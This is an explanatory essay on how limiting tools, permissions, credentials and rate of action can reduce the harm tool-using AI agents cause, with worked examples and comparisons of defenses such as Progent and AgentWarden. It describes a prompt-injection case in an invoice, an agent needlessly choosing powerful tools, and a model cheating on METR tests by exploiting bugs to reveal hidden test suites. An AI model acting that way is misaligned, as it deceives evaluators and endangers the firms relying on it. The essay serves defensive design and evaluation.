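# Technical and design limits that could keep AI agents built from combined components from becoming destructive

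## What makes an agent built from several parts dangerous, and what counts as a limit?

An AI agent is a system in which a model works on a task by choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents as systems that "can determine what actions to take and then take them". Businesses already use agents to write software, answer customers and handle routine office tasks.

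A language model can do none of this without a scaffold, the ordinary software that runs the loop, calls the tools and stores the memory. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explained in early 2024 that simple scaffolding software can read a model's output as commands and execute them. The loop is decades older than language models. According to *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026), the model used to be the whole application and is now one component in a control loop, alongside search, code execution, external memory and monitoring.

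How much damage an agent can do depends on both the model and what it is connected to. A model that is fairly harmless in a chat window is much more dangerous with a bank login. Engineers can limit the possible damage by changing the model, the components attached to it, or both.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a small firm runs an office agent made up of a model, a scaffold, a mail tool, a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer), a memory file and a credential for the firm's bank account. A tool here is a function the model can ask the scaffold to run. The manager asks the agent to pay the cleaning contractor's March invoice if it matches the contract.

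Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request, and an office agent would work in much the same way:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools, the memory file and the manager's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a mailbox search for the March invoice.
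3. The scaffold runs the search, appends the mail it found to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The model requests a shell command that opens the contract and prints the monthly fee. The scaffold runs the command and appends the output. The sums match.
5. The model requests a payment of $840 to the account number on the invoice. The scaffold attaches the credential and sends the order to the bank.
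6. The model requests a new line in the memory file with the contractor's account number. Then it produces a message for the manager, and the loop stops.

Six steps is short. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user.

The model in this story only produced a line of text, and the scaffold dealt with the bank. Some designs use this separation for protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a "runtime core", the innermost part of the scaffold, that can guard credentials and parts of the memory from the other components. In such a design, the model could trigger a payment without reading the password. That makes the password harder to steal, but any payment the model triggers still goes through.

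| Part | What it adds | What the agent could not do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Picks the next step from what it has read | Handle a request that nobody scripted in advance |
| Scaffold | Runs the loop and carries out requests | Act at all: the requests would stay text |
| Mail tool | Reads and sends messages in the firm's name | Find the invoice, or write to strangers |
| Shell | Opens, changes and deletes files, runs programs | Check the contract, or wipe the folder it is in |
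| Memory file | Carries facts from one task to the next | Reuse last month's account number, right or wrong |
| Payment credential | Gives the agent authority at the bank | Move money |

The parts are less separate than the table suggests, because a general tool can do the work of a specific one. If the firm removes the mail tool but the shell can reach the internet and a file contains a mail password, the agent can still send mail. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that "computer use" agents, whose main tool is a whole computer with a browser, can take any action that a person at that machine could take.

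IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, including whether it can only read from a system or also write to it. Autonomy is how much it decides for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The firm can change either one without changing the model. It can reduce the office agent's action-space by using a bank credential that only shows balances, or reduce its autonomy by requiring the manager to confirm each payment.

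The loop is also vulnerable at step 3. The contractor's mail enters the same prompt as the manager's request, and both are text to the model. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), tool outputs typically return to the agent's context "without explicit trust marking". If someone has added a line to the invoice telling the reader to pay a different account and forward the client list to an outside address, the model may act on it. This is prompt injection, where an agent reads material containing text that it wrongly follows as an instruction.

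Prompt injection shows how the parts can combine to cause harm. The mail tool brings in the attacker's text, the agent uses the credential to pay the attacker, and the memory file still holds the false account number in April, long after the original mail is gone. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) lists this persistence in memory as a growing threat, because agents keep more and more of their context from one session to the next. Without tools or memory, a model that read the same invoice could at worst give the manager bad advice.

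### From ordinary error to destruction

An agent's destructive potential is the worst harm it could plausibly cause with the abilities, access and time it has. The harm that matters here is severe, spreads beyond the task at hand and is hard to reverse. Most of what goes wrong with agents is minor, such as when the office agent pays the contractor twice and the contractor sends the money back. But if the office agent's shell can reach both the file server and the backups, its destructive potential includes the loss of all the firm's records, even if its worst mistakes for years are double payments.

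The size of an initial loss does not determine whether it can be reversed, so reversibility needs separate attention. A firm whose archive is deleted loses an afternoon if it has a copy in another building, but may go out of business if it has none. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the same reasoning to whole societies in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They argue that two catastrophes with comparable losses could lead to very different futures if only one leaves people with the knowledge and coordination to rebuild. They reserve the word "existential" for human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent loss of human influence over the future. In their view, evidence that an AI system could cause severe disruption does not establish that it could cause any of these. The distinction is useful because much writing about AI risk fails to separate the two.

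Risk also depends on how likely a failure is, as well as how much it could destroy. If *p* is the chance that a task goes wrong and *D* is the loss when it does, the expected loss per task is *p* × *D*. Suppose an agent botches one payment in 1,000, with at most $500 at stake each time. Its expected loss is at most 50 cents per payment. If the firm switches to a better model that errs once in 10,000 payments, and is pleased enough with it to raise the ceiling to $50,000, the expected loss could be as high as $5 per payment, ten times the earlier maximum, even though the agent is ten times more reliable.

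Anthropic reports a similar pattern with its own models. Better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the blast radius, the security engineers' term for everything that one failure could damage, grows with the models' capabilities and access. By May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier.

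Average outcomes are a misleading measure of danger when some losses can't be repaired. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an unlikely but very severe event can be just as worrying as a likely one, and that people tend to dismiss such events as unrealistic. They add that greater capability raises both the probability and the severity. An AI system needs certain abilities to escape control, and further abilities, such as designing biological weapons, increase the damage it could do afterwards.

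### Two accounts of what danger requires

If danger has identifiable ingredients, removing one of them might be enough. Bengio and colleagues defend roughly this position. They name three "pillars of agency", each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system in its surroundings, whatever it is able or inclined to do. The authors' illustration is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent and yet has no way to act on the world.
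- Goal-directedness is the tendency to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it, because it favors winning over losing. A classifier that only learns to match its data does not, until someone tells it to weigh one kind of answer more heavily than another.

They claim that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they discuss, and conclude that eliminating any one would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. They propose Scientist AI, a question-answering system designed to have no goals and very few affordances. Their argument requires restricting only one pillar, but they restrict two because, they argue, agency comes in degrees and safety needs redundancy.

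In the office agent, the pillars do not correspond one-to-one with the parts. Intelligence comes mostly from the model, and affordances come from the tools and the credential. Goal-directedness has at least two sources. Training on human feedback instills some of it in the model, and the scaffold can supply it even when the model lacks it. Bengio and colleagues note that an untuned language model can serve a goal if the scaffold writes the goal into every prompt. They concede that a user could turn their Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

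Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, use a longer list. For harm that an AI system causes by acting on its own, they consider five dimensions together with the state of the safeguards. Applied to the office agent, these are:

- capability: can it match an invoice to a contract, or write a working shell command?
- autonomy: how many steps does it take before a person looks?
- access: which mailboxes, files and accounts can it reach?
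- persistence: does it keep a memory, or run every night on a schedule?
- strategic competence: can it anticipate how people and other systems will respond, and change its plan when they block it?
- weak safeguards: is there a spending cap, and does anyone read the logs?

The paper expresses the potential for consequential action as Π = *g*(*C*, *A*, *X*, *P*, *S*), with one letter for each of the first five items (*X* is access), and deliberately leaves the function *g* unspecified. Because the terms have no scale and the paper doesn't estimate how they interact, the formula works as a list of things to investigate but cannot give a probability. The paper describes such properties as "neither a universal checklist nor sufficient conditions for catastrophe". A person with bad intentions can do great harm through a system with almost no autonomy, and a system with no persistence can cause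 lasting effects through one brief action. A system can also have every property to a high degree and harm nobody, because its safeguards hold or because it never misbehaves.

How far do the two accounts conflict? Less than it first appears, I would have to say if forced to choose,

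## Do agents' own weaknesses keep them from doing great harm?

In April 2023 a user set up an agent named ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity". It ran on AutoGPT, an early scaffold that took one high-level goal and let a language model write and carry out the steps. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, the agent planned to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. It made a few Google searches and came across the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear weapon, but could do nothing worse than tweet about it.

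ChaosGPT lacked both the ability and the means to do great harm. Agents built on AutoGPT struggled with long-term planning and repeated their mistakes, so their longer plans soon failed. Even a brilliant planner with only a search engine and a Twitter account would have needed to acquire much more before it could hurt people on a large scale.

Agents have mostly overcome their earlier lack of ability. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

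The remaining part of the 2023 reassurance rests on two premises. The first is that severe harm takes a long run of correct steps, and agents make too many mistakes to complete one. The second is that severe harm takes resources, and agents own nothing. These premises fail in different ways, so they need separate checks.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of finishing *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

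This assumes that nobody repairs anything. In practice agents run tests, read error messages and try again. Let *r* be the reliability of one attempt at a step and *c* the share of errors that a check catches, and allow one retry. A step now fails only if the error slips past the check or the retry goes wrong too, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)(1 − *cr*). With *r* at 99%:

| Share of errors caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
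| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 34% |
| All | 99% | 90% |

So a good check helps the agent about as much as cutting its error rate tenfold. This is a large part of why the 2023 calculation proved too pessimistic.

Checks work only when a wrong result can be distinguished from a right one, though. A failing test exposes a mistake in a program, but a bank issues the same confirmation whether a payment goes to the right account or the wrong one. After catching an error, an agent must also fix it. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

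The table also assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts, which overstates how much retrying helps. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a mixed task, it would complete about half of all the tasks with one attempt at each. Six attempts at each task, with a perfect check to identify any success, would raise that only to about two thirds, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks that the agent always fails.

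### Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, compares agents with people. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

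In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) described an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labor the agent can replace with a 50% success rate. This is different from how long the agent can work unattended, since an agent with a horizon of several hours may finish a task that takes a person that long in a fraction of the time. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up and run them in parallel.

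A coin toss is a low standard for most work. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert the 50% horizon into stricter ones. If an agent faces the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task (measured in human time), its success falls off like the decay of a radioactive element, with the horizon *h* as the half-life. For a task of length *t*:

success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

This is the compounding sum again in continuous form. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right, without repair, has a half-life of about 69 steps. Solving the formula for *t* gives the longest task at which the agent meets a given standard:

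| Required success | Longest task if *h* = 16 hours | Longest task if *h* = 40 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 13 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

Under this model, an agent that completes half of all two-day tasks is still not reliable enough to do a half-hour task unsupervised if one failure in a hundred is too many.

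I would not rely heavily on the bottom rows. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more short tasks and every broken task would shift the result. There is also evidence against a constant risk of failure per minute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A constant risk would make the half-hour tasks much harder than the 2-minute ones. The GPT-5 result is also evidence against it, because if every task near the horizon carried the same risk, the agent would not always pass one third of them and always fail another third. The formula is a useful reminder of how fast task length shrinks as the required success rate rises, but it is less useful for forecasting how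 an agent will do on any particular job.

### The latest figures

The horizons have grown quickly, and their error bars have widened. In a January note, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, METR's Ajeya Cotra gave a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that guess much too conservative.

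The interval is so wide because the test had too few hard tasks. It could not distinguish well between strong models that completed nearly all of its tasks, and for many of the longest tasks METR had only estimates of how long people would need. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

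In November METR released a longer suite with more open-ended work, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

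The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, so a reported horizon of a week might mean two days or more than two weeks.

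### From test tasks to real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success. Most work has neither property, and agents do worse on it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites November figures from OpenAI, whose agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They passed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model.

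In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) used such company data to criticize the horizon charts. His reconstruction gave the best models of September 1 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. The central estimates from OpenAI's and Google's internal work implied real-work horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. When he compared similar models, the gaps narrowed to 33 and 41 times.

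Those ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam converted a general index of benchmark scores into horizons instead of using direct METR measurements. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If a fifth of the jobs that employees hand over are impossible, no agent can meet it. Naam discusses both objections. Even if the ratios were several times smaller, the agents would still be far less dependable on real work than on tests.

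Models are also weak at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But this weakness may not last. The same article reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design within a year.

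Agents' weaknesses are partly reassuring. A plan to cause a catastrophe would probably look more like messy real work than like a METR task. It would run for months, depend on guesses about how people react, and give little feedback before the end. Agents are currently bad at work that combines these features.

### Harm that needs only one success, or one mistake

The compounding sum protects people only from harm that requires every step to go right. A lot of harm isn't like that.

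If an attack works one time in twenty, an agent that tries it against 100 different companies has a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one, provided the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the early failures. The attacker loses little more than some computing time to the agent's unreliability. Retrying helps those who can fail without serious loss, which is usually true of attackers but rarely of someone who owns the only copy of something.

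An agent needs even less skill to cause harm by accident. Suppose the small firm with the office agent asks it to move its records to a new file server. The agent copies the files, checks the copies and deletes the originals. If the copies are incomplete and the check fails to detect this, the firm loses records because the agent was able to delete the originals. A less capable agent might have failed to log in, which would have left the records intact.

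Rare accidents become routine when agents take enough steps. If a company's agents take a million steps a day and get 99.9% of them right, they still take 1,000 wrong steps a day. If one wrong step in 100,000 destroys something irreplaceable, the company should expect such a loss about every 100 days. A shorter time horizon would not prevent these losses, because each takes a single step.

Some failures on METR's tests are also poor evidence of weakness. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. The model once packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and another time it extracted hidden source code containing the expected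 answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these runs. A strict evaluator would record them as failures, but breaking into a test suite takes some skill, and that skill would worry the owner of a real system more than an honest failure would.

### What an agent cannot supply for itself

The second premise is that an agent depends on resources. Its model runs on computers that somebody else owns and pays for. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's most intensive users ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. A modest agent costs far less, but none is free to run. To act on the world, an agent also needs accounts, which providers can close, and money, which has to come from someone. Physical tasks require machines or people to do the work, and most plans of any size need people who cooperate or at least do not interfere.

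Sienicki and Sienicki argue, under the heading "Why Intelligence Alone Is Not Enough", that an AI system's effective power depends on its cognitive ability, its resources, the authority people delegate to it, its coordination with other systems and institutions, and its surroundings. For example, a very capable model without the authority to make a payment can recommend one, but someone else decides whether to make it.

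Their paper points out several gaps in this protection. A system may have technical access beyond its formal authority. It can influence a person who holds the authority it lacks. Operators may also widen its role over time, so its restrictions on the first day are weak evidence of its restrictions a year later.

The office agent's dependence on people may offer little protection in practice. It owns no computer, money or mailbox, but the firm provides all three because the agent couldn't pay the cleaner without them. ChaosGPT likewise got its goal from a person who typed it in. The Center for AI Safety concluded from the case that once someone builds an AI system capable of severe harm, only one person needs to ask for that harm. The protection from an agent's dependence on human cooperation ranges from strong, if it needs a nation's help, to weak, if it needs one volunteer.

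### RAND's study of extinction

Causing human extinction would require more resources from an agent than any other harm, so it is the hardest test of the resource argument. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization known for its work on national security, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the report's three scenarios, in which AI contributes to a nuclear war, creates and spreads pathogens, or alters the climate through malicious geoengineering.

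RAND's researchers found that extinction would be extremely hard to cause in each scenario, though they did not call it impossible. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the study, made the argument for a general audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. According to the summary in ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to cause extinction, and pandemics are a bigger threat.

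Human extinction would be hard to cause, in large part because people live nearly everywhere, in very different conditions, and they adapt. A disaster that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive. Vermeer and colleagues also listed four things that an AI system would need to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people without detection, and the ability to keep running with no humans to maintain it. The last would be very hard to achieve while power stations and chip factories need staff.

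The RAND study implies little about harms short of extinction, and it doesn't claim otherwise. A pandemic that killed one person in a hundred would be far from extinction but still among the worst events in history. According to The Sociable, the researchers warned that AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and granted it the power to make decisions. All three conditions are human choices, and none requires the agent to keep running after its maintainers are gone.

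Sienicki and Sienicki likewise insist that an argument for extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. They distinguish severe disruption from extinction, so an agent that could not wipe out humanity might still be able to wreck a hospital network or a power grid. People who cite the RAND study as general reassurance about agents are therefore claiming more than it shows.

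### Which weaknesses will last?

Unreliability on tasks with a clear test of success is disappearing fastest. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year, and under Ord's formula every task length in the table will grow by the same factor. The length of task that agents can complete with 99% success would rise from 35 minutes to nearly six hours. The trend may slow before then, but a safety argument is weak if it fails when the trend continues for another year.

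Poor judgment and unreliability in messy work seem to be fading more slowly, but nobody has a good measure of how fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. These weaknesses could therefore shrink a good deal before a test detected the change, which is a problem for anyone relying on them.

Developers could in principle keep agents unreliable on purpose by shipping worse models, but customers pay for fewer mistakes. A general handicap would also make an agent worse at checking its work, noticing a suspicious invoice and stopping when something looks wrong. It would make long, elaborate plots less likely but ordinary accidents more likely, and such plots are already the less likely kind of harm.

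Dependence on outside resources is a better candidate. It remains when the model improves, although a more capable agent would find it easier to earn money, steal a password or persuade someone to help. People can also preserve it without making the agent worse at its job. A firm can pay for the agent's computing from an account the agent cannot access, issue credentials that expire when the task ends, and require human approval for any action that moves money or machinery. Restrictions on equipment and laboratories work on the same principle. These measures deliberately withhold resources that the agent might otherwise lack only by chance, in which case an employee who finds the lack inconvenient can end it by giving the agent a password.

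## How far does cutting an agent's tools and permissions reduce the harm it can do?

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its present task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out for ordinary computer systems in 1975. The rule is harder to apply to agents. A payroll program does the same few things every month, so its owner can list the permissions it needs, but nobody knows in advance exactly which steps an agent will take. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this flexibility makes agents valuable but also tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

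Governments recommend restricting agents' access anyway. IMDA asks developers to limit the tools available to each agent, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology advises against giving agents administrator privileges. Recent guidance also recommends adjusting an agent's access as its task changes and requiring explicit authorization for any increase.

### From a list of tools to a check on every call

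The first step in limiting an agent's access is to list its tools and what each can do. Agents often have more access than their tasks need. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, offered at least 15 tools to every session, including a shell, although summarizing a document took only one. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found that six of the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail requested more access than their functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete mail, although the interface offered only reading.

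Next, the firm sorts the actions by how easily it could reverse them and how much they affect. For the office agent, the result might look like this:

| | Affects one item | Affects many items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to undo | Draft a reply | Relabel every invoice |
| Hard to undo | Pay a bill | Delete the archive |

Such a table understates the risk of reading, because reading changes nothing. An agent that can read the client list and send mail could disclose the list, and nobody can undo a disclosure. Anthropic applies this kind of sorting in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which can open a folder in read-only mode, read-write mode, or a mode that allows writing but not deletion. The last mode is useful, though overwriting a file can lose as much as deleting it unless the system keeps old versions.

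The third step is to issue credentials that cover one task and then expire. Most web services use OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in a user's account without the password. OAuth permissions usually cover a type of action, such as starting a transfer, rather than the particular transfer the user wants. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a user tells an agent to pay $100 under a $500 limit, which would let the agent pay $499. A credential for the cleaner's invoice would instead permit one payment of $840 to one account and expire within minutes. Expiry matters because a system can check every call correctly and still leave unused authority behind when the task ends. *CreepScope* (2026) treats checking calls and removing unused authority as separate properties.

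Finally, an ordinary program outside the model checks each call before it runs. It compares the tool's name and arguments (such as the recipient, amount or file path) with a set of rules, and refuses any call the rules don't allow. Developers who use a standard framework may have to add this check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, which let developers choose an agent's tools but did not authorize individual calls by default.

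Many models, when left to choose, use more powerful tools than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three modest tools and three powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a powerful tool needlessly in more than 30% of cases, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 more after trying one modest tool and in another 35 after trying two. The failures were temporary faults, such as connection errors, that didn't call for a more powerful tool. Once tools began to fail, instructions to prefer modest ones helped only a little. Extra training helped much more, but the resulting limit is still one the model has learned.

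### A database agent at three levels of access

Suppose a firm has 200,000 customer records, many of them duplicates, and wants an agent to merge them. It could give the agent any of three levels of access:

| Access | What the agent does | Worst outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | Lists likely duplicates for staff to merge | Every record it can read leaks |
| Write access to a copy | Merges the duplicates in the copy | The records leak, or the firm installs a badly damaged copy |
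| Write access to live data | Merges the duplicates directly | The firm loses or corrupts all its records, and the damage spreads to the backups |

With read-only access, the agent can't alter a record, but it can still produce a bad list, and staff who follow it without checking will do the damage themselves. It can also slow the live database with heavy queries. These risks are small compared with losing the data. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to a live system.

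An agent can do the whole job with write access to a copy of the data, and the firm loses little if the agent ruins the copy. The danger comes when someone replaces the live data with the result. If 1% of the merges are wrong, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of containing at least one bad merge, but it could easily miss a rarer error. The copy also holds the same names and addresses as the original, so using a copy does nothing to prevent a leak unless the firm masks those details first.

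The harm an agent can do with write access to live data depends on what its credential allows. If the agent can run any command, one wrong line may empty the database. If it can only merge records, at most 100 an hour, and someone checks the results every day, it can damage 2,400 records before the check, or 1.2% of the total. This limit also slows the agent, which would need at least 83 days to work through all the records.

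The middle option is usually best for a job like this, because the agent can still do almost all of its useful work. It isn't always available, though. A firm can test a payment on a simulated bank account, but it eventually has to pay the cleaner with real money.

### Limits on amount, speed and time

A rate limit caps how much damage can build up before someone notices. If an agent can take *r* actions a day, each action can lose at most *v*, and *t* days pass between checks, the loss before a check is at most *r* × *v* × *t*. An office agent that can make five payments a day of up to $2,000 each could lose $70,000 between weekly checks. A budget of $5,000 a month would limit that month's loss to $5,000 even if nobody checked. A cap on each payment does little without a limit on the total, because the agent can split a large sum into many small payments.

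Budgets for computing time or tool calls similarly limit how many times an attacker can retry. If each attempt has a one in twenty chance of succeeding, a budget that stops the attack after ten attempts keeps its overall chance of success to 40%. A hard stop can also interrupt legitimate work, so the firm needs tools that either complete a change or leave everything as it was.

When a single call can delete the archive, a delay helps but a rate limit doesn't. The firm can hold payments to new accounts for a day, or move deleted files to a folder that it empties after a month. Staged execution adds a check between steps, for example by letting the agent change 1% of the records and continue only if the totals still match. These measures slow the work, and a delay only helps if someone reviews the agent's actions before it ends.

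Backups let a firm undo many of an agent's mistakes, provided the agent has no credential that can alter the backups. They cannot undo a data leak or a completed payment. They also fail when the damage goes unnoticed for longer than the firm keeps old copies.

Ending an agent's session after a few hours, revoking its credentials and deleting its temporary memory limits how long a mistake or a planted instruction can affect it. The agent has to reconstruct what it had learned in the next session, which will annoy users who want it to remember details such as their suppliers.

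All these limits weaken if the agent can create other agents. Ten sub-agents with a $5,000 budget each have $50,000 between them. Sidik and Rokach's system, AgentWarden, never lets an agent start another. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a less drastic design for coding agents, in which the host limits authority for the whole task before the agent has read any outside text, and sub-agents get their authority from within that limit.

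### Permissions that change with the task

A fixed set of permissions has to cover every task the agent might do, so it is broader than most tasks need. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes choosing permissions for each task, up to a limit set for the agent's role, and banning dangerous combinations. An agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. The difficulty is deciding what each task needs. If a language model decides, an attacker may be able to fool that model as well as the agent.

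AgentWarden sorts each session into one of six task types and removes the tools that type doesn't need. It cut the tool list by 73% for summarizing. In a run of 500 tasks, it blocked all 70 shell calls and all 8 attempts to start another agent. Of the 100 hostile tasks in that run, the router that checks calls stopped 38 and the model refused 54. The other 8 led to no dangerous call.

AgentWarden did far worse on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails, web pages and files an agent reads during everyday tasks. Across 949 attacks, it reduced the success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in tool outputs, while AgentWarden controls tool calls. That explanation seems incomplete, since an injected instruction to send money does harm only when the agent makes the call. The bigger problem is that the attacks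 often use tools the task also needs. An agent that answers email must have an email tool, and an injected instruction can make it use that tool to forward the inbox to an attacker.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the limit on the arguments as well. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize 20 recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. Progent works as follows:

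1. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for the calls it requires. A separate program blocks every call that no rule allows.
2. When a tool returns new information, the model proposes new rules. Once the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", for example, it can restrict messages to that recipient.
3. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions exactly, determines whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones did not.
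4. If they allow nothing new, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise the expansion needs approval.

An email with instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger may cause the model that writes the rules to allow the forwarding, but the solver will still identify the new permission as an expansion. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions.

MiniScope changes an agent's permissions by prompting the user, much as a phone does when an app first tries to use the camera. It groups a service's operations by their OAuth permissions, calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan, and lets the user allow that set once or always. Zhu and colleagues compared this calculation with having a language model choose the permissions. Commercial models found the smallest set for 70–83% of requests, and open models for 20–34%.

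| System | Test | Harm prevented | Useful work lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentWarden | AgentDojo | Attack success fell from 90.3% to 88.9% | Completed tasks fell from 90.7% to 89.7% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little or none |
| Progent | ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark | Attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Little or none |
| MiniScope | Synthetic requests for ten real applications | Not measured as attack success | 1–6% more running time, and 18–60% of simulated Gmail requests needed confirmation |

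The AgentDojo rows are not directly comparable because AgentWarden's test used DeepSeek-chat and Progent's used GPT-4o, which fell for far fewer of the attacks even without a defense. Both models are also well behind current ones. Still, Progent stopped about 97% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, while AgentWarden stopped less than 2%, and the choice of model probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Another defense in Progent's tests, which removed whole tools before the task began and ignored the arguments passed to them, also stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more useful work.

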